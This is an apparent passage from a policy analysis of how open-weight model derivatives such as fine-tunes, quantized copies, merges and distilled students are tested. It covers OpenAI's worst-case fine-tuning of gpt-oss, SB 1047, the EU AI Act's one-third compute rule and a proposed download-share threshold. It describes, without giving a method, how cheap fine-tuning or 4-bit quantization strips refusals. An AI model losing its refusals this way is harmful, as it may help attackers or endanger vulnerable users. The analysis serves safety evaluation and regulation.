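The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 recommendations among those 11, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The review improved the test. For example, OpenAI added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and wrote TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that a model could not have memorised from the internet.

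METR's main remaining concern was the limit for High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgment. OpenAI later added that it has preset internal thresholds for biology, but it didn't share them or the reasons for them.

This is a serious gap because o3 was already close to the limit. It had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations at the time, all except ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests did not. That seems reasonable, and o3 also fell short of the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench. Still, outsiders can check only that the gpt-oss derivative was mostly weaker than o3, not how far either model was from High.

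### Derivatives that are dangerous in other ways

Even a perfect worst-case test would cover only the kind of danger it measured. OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss could help people who wanted to cause a catastrophe. Most people who use a derivative have no such aim, but they can still be harmed if, without their knowing it, the model has stopped refusing harmful requests or become unreliable.

OpenAI's team first showed that they could remove almost all of gpt-oss's refusals while keeping its general abilities. They then measured how much this would help an attacker. The result is of little use in judging the risk when a school fine-tunes gpt-oss as a homework helper and accidentally weakens its refusals, as can happen with harmless training data. The model might then encourage a student to self-harm, even if it is useless for making a weapon.

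Unreliability is a more basic problem for the argument, because ranking models by unreliability can reverse their ranking by usefulness to attackers. A model that gets its facts right is more useful to an attacker but less dangerous to a patient asking about a dose, so no single derivative can be the worst case for both risks. The two gpt-oss models show the difference, although neither is a derivative of the other. The smaller one is less capable, so a test of the larger one should cover it for weapons risks. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the smaller model answered 91.4 percent wrongly and the larger one 78.2 percent, both without web access.

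Toxicologists can give animals a very high dose and draw conclusions about lower ones because doses of a drug form a single scale. Model derivatives can't be ranked this way, so anyone relying on a worst case would need a separate one for each kind of harm. It isn't clear how to find the worst case for harms like emergent misalignment.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in risk, and that others, such as how often a model makes things up, could matter. OpenAI tested refusals, jailbreaks and factual errors in the models it released, but those results apply only to the parent models. Tse and colleagues class the accidental loss of safety as an "accident risk", separate from misuse. This is a better way to divide the problem.

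### Other open-weight developers

As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported a test of this kind before release. They checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma3, and found such a test reported only for gpt-oss. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them.

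It is less clear what developers did before their 2026 releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model's weights. By November, at least one developer, Z.AI, had endorsed worst-case testing. The Chinese company, which makes the GLM models, worked on a framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In it, Tse and colleagues call capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open release.

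The framework's example of a careful release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework's account doesn't specify whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence that Z.AI has repeated OpenAI's test.

Outside researchers can do some of this work after a release. *TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Such results help people choose between models and help developers plan their next release, but they come too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

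### The EU requirement on elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full abilities during an evaluation. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, many AI companies include it in their policies. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, came out less than a month before gpt-oss. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation on their most capable models, those with what EU law calls systemic risk. Their elicitation must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods.

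OpenAI's test is close to what the Code calls for in biology and cybersecurity. The Code is stricter about time. It treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, whereas OpenAI limited its reviewers to changes that would take 14. The Code is also broader, because its elicitation requirement covers a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Signatories must also match their elicitation to the conditions in which they expect people to use the model. That could bring in some of the risks to ordinary users, although the Code's examples are tools and supporting software and don't include later fine-tuning by customers.

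The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, checked what eight developers had reported against the elicitation requirement. It found relevant methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no mention of any for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Z.ai's GLM-4.6, which are all open-weight models.

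A separate provision requires signatories to test how well their safeguards hold up, including against fine-tuning attacks, but only to the extent that they rely on those safeguards to justify accepting the risk. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals. A developer who argues this way may therefore have little duty under the provision to test how easily ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals by accident.

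## Who must test a modified model under SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

OpenAI tested its worst-case derivatives of gpt-oss voluntarily. In 2024, California nearly required developers of the largest models to plan for derivatives too. The EU's AI Act now applies to general-purpose models, and the European Commission has explained when someone who modifies one takes on a developer's legal duties. Both approaches depend heavily on how much computing power the modification takes.

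### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have applied to "covered models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol before training it, including a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. The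 developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill listed four kinds of "covered model derivative":

- an unmodified copy
- a copy changed after training by some means other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

A quantized copy would belong to the second kind, and a merge probably would too. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have made a new covered model and become the developer responsible for testing it.

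SB 1047's fine-tuning clause appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million, so, read literally, it excludes any fine-tune that costs $10 million or less. An Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second at its peak. If it runs at half that speed and costs $2 an hour, $10 million buys about 9×10²⁴ operations. The clause would then apply only to fine-tunes between that amount and 3×10²⁵ operations, and would not cover a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to remove its refusals.

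The California Legislature presumably meant to include anything below either limit. The mistake might not have mattered much for testing, because the developer also had to explain in its protocol how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications". The legislature defined these to include any fine-tuning and any removal of safeguards, regardless of cost.

Few models would have been large enough for SB 1047 to apply. On the same assumptions, the $4.2 million training run for gpt-oss-120b took roughly 4×10²⁴ operations. Both figures are less than a twentieth of the bill's thresholds for cost and computation.

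### Should the original developer be responsible?

The case for making the original developer test derivatives is strong when they could cause a catastrophe. The developer has the money and expertise, and only it can decide not to release the weights. It also knows that people will modify the model, since removing refusals is common and costs little money. If the duty fell on whoever modified the model, people who build dangerous derivatives would be especially unlikely to test them.

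Supporters also argued that the bill would not affect most people. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi emphasised that its main duties applied to those who used at least $100 million of computing to train a model or spent at least $10 million fine-tuning one. A campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, added that developers could still open-source a covered model after running safety tests and making a reasonable judgment about the risk.

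Developers of open models, including Meta, objected to SB 1047 because they can't foresee or control what others do with their weights. An engine maker doesn't test every vehicle that someone might build around its engine. The developers also worried that "reasonable care" was too vague a standard for a company deciding whether to publish a model, and that the safest legal choice would be not to publish.

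The legislature had answered some of this by the time the bill passed. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, not copies on other people's computers. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm.

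But it could not remove the main conflict. If tests show that a fine-tuned copy of a closed model would be dangerous, the developer can restrict fine-tuning. The developer of an open model can't, so it might have to withhold the weights. Opponents feared this result, but many supporters would have thought it correct.

The objection that developers can't foresee modifications is stronger for the other harms that derivatives cause. A developer can estimate how much fine-tuning would help someone make a weapon, as OpenAI did, but is unlikely to be able to predict which of many harmless datasets will make a copy misaligned. SB 1047 didn't require such predictions, because a misaligned copy would rarely cause critical harm. The bill also wouldn't have helped a school whose homework helper no longer refused harmful requests.

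Newsom argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it does not require them to test any category of derivative. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits in response to objections, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

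### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Act, people can modify a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify when it does. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

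If the original provider quantizes, merges or distils its own model, the Commission generally treats the result as a version of the same model, and the provider's duties continue to apply to it. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

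As an indication of a significant change, the Commission uses a third of the original model's training compute. If C is the number of operations used to train the parent and M the number used to modify it, the modifier normally becomes a provider when

M > C/3

Many developers don't publish the parent model's training compute, C. A modifier who can't find or estimate C uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3×10²⁴) if the parent is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3×10²²) if it isn't. The Commission regards 10²³ operations as typical for training a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, and uses that figure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

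The table compares this threshold with SB 1047's for parents of different sizes.

| Operations used to train the parent | SB 1047: new covered model from | EU: modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Parent not covered | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| 2×10²⁶ | 3×10²⁵, if cost exceeds $10 million | 6.7×10²⁵ |
| 10²⁷ | 3×10²⁵, if cost exceeds $10 million | 3.3×10²⁶ |

The two thresholds are almost the same for a parent model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations. For larger parents, California would have made the modifier responsible at a much lower amount of compute.

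### Why the EU threshold is so high

The Commission starts from the usual EU approach to product safety, in which a major overhaul, unlike a small repair, can turn an existing product into a new one. It expects training on the scale of C/3 to change a model enough that regulators and customers need new information. The modifier will probably also have used a lot of new data, which matters because the AI Act requires providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

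When the parent model has systemic risk, the European Commission also considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is close to California's position in SB 1047.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Someone modifying a large model would therefore reach a fixed threshold after less training than someone modifying a small one. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly "forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that most developers should be free to build on existing models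 without an excessive burden.

Avoiding duplicate documentation is a sensible aim. The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Hugging Face has well over a million models, many of them small changes to a few parents. If each uploader had to document the whole model, they would mostly produce copies of the same documents.

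### A worked example

For a large language model of the usual kind, the Commission accepts this estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6PD

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads in training. Suppose a parent has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about

6 × (8×10⁹) × (15×10¹²) = 7.2×10²³ operations

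and a third of that is 2.4×10²³. Someone then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which takes about

6 × (8×10⁹) × (10×10⁶) = 4.8×10¹⁷ operations.

The fine-tune's compute is 500,000 times below the threshold. The model's size, P, cancels out when it is the same in both calculations, so to reach the threshold the modifier would need to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or 5 trillion. If the modifier didn't know the parent model's compute and had to use the fallback threshold of 3.3×10²², the fine-tune would still be about 70,000 times too small.

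The next table lists other changes to the same model. It assumes full fine-tuning with one pass through the data and, in the second row, 300 tokens per example.

| Modification | Operations | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average with another 8-billion-parameter model | 2.4×10¹⁰ | 10 trillion |
| Fine-tuning on 100 examples | 1.4×10¹⁵ | 170 million |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8×10¹⁷ | 500,000 |
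| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 4.8×10¹⁹ | 5,000 |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4×10²³ | At the threshold |

Quantization by rounding isn't in the table because it needs no training at all.

Reaching the threshold for a model this small would take 2.4×10²³ operations. Under the earlier assumptions about H100 chips, that would require about 135,000 chip-hours and cost $270,000. A company might spend that much to teach the model a new language, but hardly anyone who publishes an ordinary fine-tune, merge or quantized copy would spend close to it.

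### What compute fails to measure

Compute is a reasonable guide to some of the changes the Commission cares about. A model trained on another 5 trillion tokens has probably gained knowledge or skills, and its new provider has used a lot of data that may be under copyright. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a hundred examples won't make it a leading model.

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether it still refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples or converting the model to 4-bit precision can remove most refusals, while a longer fine-tune may leave them intact. A compute threshold can therefore require testing for a safer copy while exempting a less safe one.

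Systemic risk is a harder case because it depends on a model's capabilities and on whether the model uses them to help an attacker. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could greatly change the risk it poses while barely changing its capabilities or training compute. The Commission calls the one-third threshold an "indicative" criterion and insists on judging each case, so it could decide that a small fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But its FAQ presents the threshold almost as a fixed rule, so a modifier who read it would have little reason to expect such a decision.

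A threshold for each modification may also miss a long series of them. Suppose five companies each take the previous company's model and train it further, using a fifth of the original training compute. Together they double the total compute, but none uses more than a third of the original amount. The Commission doesn't explain how to add up changes by different people. Chains that use this much compute are probably rare today, although chains that use less are common in model families like granite-3.1's.

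### What a new provider has to do

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold may not have to run any safety tests. For most models, the modifier's duties as the new provider cover only the modification. The modifier must add the changes to the model's technical documents, apply a copyright policy to the new data and publish a summary of that data. The documents include the results of any evaluation, but this does not require the modifier to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

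If the new provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and doesn't charge for it, most of the documentation duties no longer apply either, but the copyright policy and data summary are still required. The 8-billion-parameter parent in the example was trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so neither its original developer nor the modifier has to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

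The rules are different if the parent model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. A modifier who crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The FAQ's general statement that modifiers only have to document their changes leaves out this exception.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own website or programming interface, it may be unclear who made the modification. The European Commission considers control over the weights a factor that could be important in deciding this. OpenAI kept the weights when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the Commission might treat a similar copy as OpenAI's own version. OpenAI would then be responsible for it, however little computing the customer used.

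Companies can settle some of these questions by contract. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, recommends dividing the work of complying this way. This makes sense when one company licenses a model to another, but it is less useful when an anonymous volunteer downloads the weights and modifies them.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as systems that employers use to rank job applicants. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains that someone who modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. This doesn't depend on the one-third rule. Some small fine-tunes could therefore need testing because of what people use them for, but most of the high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027.

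### Merged and distilled models

It is unclear how the one-third rule applies to merges. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission estimates its total training compute, which for a merge includes the training of all the weights that went into it. Two separately trained parents at 6×10²⁴ operations each would therefore produce a merge at 1.2×10²⁵. The merge exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold even though neither parent does and averaging the weights takes almost no compute.

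The Commission doesn't explain whether the second parent's training also counts as compute used for the modification. If it does, merging two unrelated models of equal size always exceeds the threshold, but if only the averaging counts, almost no merge does. Most people merge fine-tunes of the same base model, so it's also unclear whether to count that model's training twice. Counting it once seems more sensible, since the second copy adds no new training.

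The European Commission has a clearer rule for distillation. The student's total compute excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute the teacher used to generate training data, even data the developer later discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. A student can therefore have a small total even if its teacher was one of the largest models. SB 1047 would also have missed many students, because a student that started with the weights of a model other than its teacher is not a copy of its teacher.

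The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distilled models directly. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would cover a serious attempt to reproduce a leading model's abilities, but not the cheaply distilled models that most people download. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, so the June clause is more useful as an example of how to write such a rule than as a guide to New York's current law.

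### Which versions the EU Code covers

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which covers testing in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

The Code defines a model more broadly than one set of weights. A model may have many versions, including ones fine-tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards. A company assessing systemic risk must consider all the versions that together create the risk. The Code specifically includes the most advanced versions, versions of these with few or no safeguards, and versions that are "used widely".

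The last group is the closest that either the Code or SB 1047 comes to the exposure thresholds for drug metabolites. It focuses on what people actually run, which can't be inferred from training compute or a model's capabilities. But the Code doesn't define "widely". A version with 2 percent of a very popular model's users might have more users than all versions of a less popular model combined.

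Whether versions made by other people count is also uncertain. A 4-bit copy that the developer publishes is plainly a version of its model. A copy that a volunteer uploads may also count, because the Code's definition doesn't require the developer to have made the version, and "use" includes use by others. But the Commission's guidelines limit the model's lifecycle to changes made by the provider or on its behalf. A cautious company would include a volunteer's copy if it were popular enough to matter, though the Commission might find it hard to penalise a company that left it out.

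A company that signs the Code must describe in its report to the EU's AI Office how safeguards and systemic risks differ between the versions it offers. If it plans a change that would materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. This is a better trigger than compute because it depends on the effect of the change, but the company has to suspect an effect before it looks for one. A developer who thinks of quantization as mere compression might see no reason to reassess the model.

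### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code lightens several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The company doesn't have to arrange outside evaluations for the risks concerned or give independent researchers free access to study them. It can also skip the six-monthly update of its report and the public summary if the model qualifies across all the relevant risks.

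The comparison uses a "safe reference model". This model must either have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company also needs enough information about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the Code assumes it has for its own models. The option for older models is generous, since some of them never had the kind of assessment the Code requires.

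Appendix 2 sets three main conditions for the new model. The company must not foresee materially different ways in which the new model could cause the risk. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except by a negligible amount. The company must also know of no other difference, including in safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk. It must justify all this in its report and allow a safety margin for uncertainty.

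These conditions work fairly well for capabilities but less well for refusals. A smaller model that does worse than its parent on good tests of biology and hacking is probably less useful for an attack. But a 4-bit copy will usually score slightly below its parent on tests of ability, which counts in its favour, and the company may know of no change in its safeguards because it hasn't measured them. Kadadekar's "hidden dangers" might have passed in this way. A company could meet this condition partly through ignorance, whereas an equivalence test would require evidence that any loss of refusals was small.

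The Code contains a partial remedy. When it compares models, "model" means a single version, so to show that its 4-bit copy is similarly safe, a company would need benchmark results for the copy itself, not only for the full-precision version. If the AI Office also expected those benchmarks to include refusals, the exemption would be much safer.

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, used the term "safely derived models", which implies descent from another model. The final Code lets a company compare unrelated models if it knows enough about both. This is an improvement in principle, because descent from a safe parent is weak evidence of safety. It also lets a company use one well-tested model as the reference for many others, so the quality of the comparison matters even more.

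### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This includes many of the parent models in the experiments on derivatives, such as Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek's R1, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

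The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems. None of the changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, affects the one-third rule. The Commission has reserved the option to revise its guidelines as experience and technology develop, which would not require amending the Act.

So far the AI Office has mostly worked through technical discussions with companies. It expects these discussions to intensify and plans to use its formal powers when they aren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The discussions may work for a few large developers with compliance departments, but they won't reach most people who make derivatives, who aren't providers under the guidelines and so have no duty to take part.

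## A 10 percent rule for model derivatives, worked through

Compute thresholds miss quantized copies and small fine-tunes, however many people use them. The FDA's decision tree for metabolites starts with exposure instead. A developer could adapt it to a released model in four steps:

1. List the derivatives that people are likely to make.
2. Measure each derivative's share of use.
3. Check whether the tests of the parent model already cover it.
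4. Test the derivatives that they don't cover.

### Finding the derivatives

A drug company can mix a new drug with liver cells to see which metabolites form. Similarly, a developer can use the derivatives of its previous models to predict those of a new one. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent are on average more similar to each other than to the parent, at least in tags such as task, language and licence. This suggests that people modify a given model in similar ways. The developer of a popular chat model can expect 4-bit copies in the usual formats, many LoRA fine-tunes, and a few merges and distilled students.

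Finding the actual derivatives after the release is harder. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026, and only 25.8 percent had tags naming the model's family. Some of the rest will be original models with no parent, but even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3 percent had no such tag. Uploaders also often copy tags from other models without correcting them. Uploaders' descriptions can fill some of the gaps. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program that searched a derivative's description for model names found the right parent in just over half of the test cases.

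### What people download

The broadest figures on use come from Hugging Face's records, which Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Their data covered 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Annotators then worked out by hand how 2,875 of the most popular models were made. These models accounted for about half of all downloads. Fine-tuned models received 21 percent of downloads, models with further large-scale pretraining 16 percent, and quantized models 4 percent.

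The 4 percent figure understates how much people now use quantized copies because it covers every year since 2020 and every kind of model, including small text and image classifiers that hardly anyone needs to compress. Quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8 percent in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025, while merges had 1.3 percent. Among models created in the year to August 2025, three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats received more than 22 percent of downloads.

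The share can be much higher for a single family of chat models. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives download counts up to 22 April 2026 for seven merged models from VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul.

| Model | Official files | Other people's copies | Other people's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin-27B-Opus | 14,000 | 30,500 | 69 |
| Darwin-35B-A3B-Opus | 9,000 | 20,500 | 69 |
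| Darwin-31B-Opus | 6,500 | 11,000 | 63 |
| Four smaller models | 3,500 | 1,600 | 31 |
| All seven | 33,000 | 63,600 | 66 |

About two thirds of the downloads were of quantized and other third-party copies. One uploader, bartowski, accounted for 45,700 downloads, more than the company's official files. The third-party share was much lower for the small models, probably because more people can run those without compressing them. These are the developer's rounded counts for one modest model family, so they may not be typical. Still, an evaluation of only the official files would have covered about a third of the downloads.

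Usage is spread very unevenly across fine-tunes. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) reports a November 2026 count of public LoRA adapters for seven widely used models. The most popular 1 percent of adapters received 30 percent of the month's downloads, and the top 10 percent received 51 percent. In a larger snapshot of 156,438 adapters, covering more parent models, the top 10 percent had a 94.2 percent share. In one company's service, five of more than a thousand adapters for a single model handled over 70 percent of the requests.

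### What download counts miss

Downloads are a poor measure of exposure, because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people counts the same as a student who tries it for an evening and deletes it. A drug's AUC doesn't have this problem, because it accounts for time. The closest equivalent for a model would be the number of requests it answers, but nobody can count those on other people's computers.

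Some downloads involve no user. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests for information about a file that don't fetch the file itself. If someone copies a whole repository of GGUF files, each file counts as a separate download. Hugging Face's ordinary figures also include repeat downloads by the same user. Longpre and colleagues had internal data that let them remove these repeats, but most developers would have to use the ordinary figures.

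A developer's share of hosted use can also differ from its share of downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models, which had 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen models. But on OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies hosting the models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had 58 percent of the traffic to the leading open models in January. Lambert and Brand also note that cloud companies keep their own copies and that some people download from other sites, such as ModelScope, but they find that the different measures mostly agree on broad trends.

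Their count of derivatives leaves out copies in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers. That suits a study of who builds on which model, but it would remove most of the copies that matter here. The "likes" that users give a model are no substitute for download counts. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between likes and downloads across 66,909 models. People seem to download quantized copies but give their likes to the originals, since quantized copies made up 14.7 percent of the most liked models and 31.1 percent of the less liked ones, with no such gap for downloads.

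With data this rough, a developer can tell a derivative with 38 percent of use from one with 3 percent, but not one with 11 percent from one with 9. The developer could handle borderline cases by testing any derivative whose plausible range of use includes the threshold.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has released a chat model and collected download figures for the whole family. The numbers in this table are invented.

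| Version | Share of downloads (%) | Above 10% of the total? | Above 10% of the original's share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35 | Already tested | Already tested |
| 4-bit build A | 38 | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit build B | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled model | 8 | No | Yes |
| 300 fine-tunes together | 5 | No single one | No single one |

A threshold of 10 percent of all downloads, like the FDA's current rule, selects the two 4-bit builds. A threshold of 10 percent of the original's share, like the FDA's 2008 rule, equals 3.5 percent of all downloads, so it also selects the distilled model. The average fine-tune has less than 0.02 percent of all downloads. Even if the three most popular fine-tunes had 30 percent of all fine-tune downloads, as in the November count, they would average only 0.5 percent of all downloads each.

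The total is the better basis for the threshold. No more than nine versions can each exceed 10 percent of it, so the developer knows the largest possible workload in advance. A threshold based on the original's share falls as people abandon the original. If the original had only 5 percent of downloads, anything above 0.5 percent would need a closer look, much as minor metabolites of vabicaserin did under the 2008 rule. The drawback of using the total is that the distilled model, the version least like the original, falls below the threshold. A developer could reasonably include it anyway, because the FDA's threshold was never meant to be the only reason for a test.

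A metabolite is the same compound in every patient, but two people can upload different 4-bit builds of the same model. If build B's downloads had been split equally between two uploaders, each would have had 7 percent, below the threshold. Adding up the downloads of all builds in the same format would prevent this. The developer would then test the most downloaded files in any format that exceeds 10 percent.

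### Whether tests of the original are enough

A drug company can usually stop at this step because at least one test species had enough of the metabolite in its blood, but a model developer has no comparable measurement.

The original's results for dangerous capabilities probably still apply to both 4-bit builds. To cover the distilled model, the developer would also need results for the model that supplied its starting weights. Results from a worst-case derivative, like the ones OpenAI made from gpt-oss, might cover the capabilities of ordinary fine-tunes if the developer trained that derivative hard enough.

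For refusals, though, Kadadekar's results mean that a good quality score can't count as evidence of coverage. A test of one build also doesn't cover another build with the same label. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared GPTQ and AWQ copies in eight combinations of model and benchmark, using five random samples of calibration text to make the copies. In five of the eight combinations, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. Singh measured accuracy, but differences between builds could also affect refusals.

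So the step that spares most drug companies a further study would spare a developer very little work on refusals, because almost every derivative above the threshold would need a test. The main exception is a build that the developer has made, tested and published itself. If build A were such a file, the version with the most users would already have its own results. This is a good reason for developers to publish 4-bit builds on the day of release, before someone else's becomes the popular choice.

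### How many prompts a test needs

An equivalence test like Kaya's reverses the usual burden of proof. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that the test starts by assuming the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the 90 percent confidence interval has to rule that out.

The tester gives the original and the copy the same prompts and labels each answer as a refusal or not. A prompt counts as +1 if only the copy refuses, −1 if only the original does, and 0 if they agree. The average is the difference in refusal rates. If the true difference is zero, the uncertainty in this average depends only on the number of prompts, n, and the share of prompts whose label changes, d. For an 80 percent chance of passing a copy with no true difference, the tester needs

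n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / margin²

With d at 0.20 and a margin of 5 points (0.05), this gives about 685 prompts. The standard error is then 1.7 points, and the confidence interval extends 1.645 times that, or 2.8 points, on either side of the measured difference. The copy passes if the whole interval fits within the margin, so the measured difference must be within 2.2 points of zero (5 minus 2.8). That distance is 1.282 standard errors, so a copy with no true difference would pass 80 percent of the time. A copy whose true difference was 5 points would have at most about a 5 percent chance of passing.

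| Share of labels that change (d) | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 170 | 480 | 1,070 |
| 0.10 | 340 | 950 | 2,140 |
| 0.20 | 685 | 1,900 | 4,280 |

Singh's data suggest that values of d between 0.10 and 0.20 are realistic. Across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, the median share of answers that changed from right to wrong or the reverse was 0.12, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 0.064 to 0.225. Refusals may behave differently, but d was 0.18 for Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B (101 of 562 prompts), so testing it would take about 615 prompts. For Kaya's 8-bit copies, where 3 to 10 percent of verdicts changed, it would have taken about 100 to 340.

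Singh's own formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which reduces the requirement to about 250 prompts at d = 0.10 and 495 at d = 0.20. But the measured difference can fall too far above or below zero, so a test of that size would pass an unchanged copy only about 60 percent of the time. If the copy truly refuses 2 percentage points less often, the tester needs about 690 prompts at d = 0.10 to show that the gap is under 5 points, twice as many as for an unchanged copy.

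Few people who release compressed models do anything like this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a margin in advance. *Offline AI Modules* (2026) describes a more careful project than most. It measures each quantized build's perplexity, gives the build 20 short prompts and compares its answers with the original's. This is a sensible way to catch a broken file, but with 20 prompts, one changed answer moves the rate by 5 percentage points, and the prompts cover greetings and simple questions, not harmful requests.

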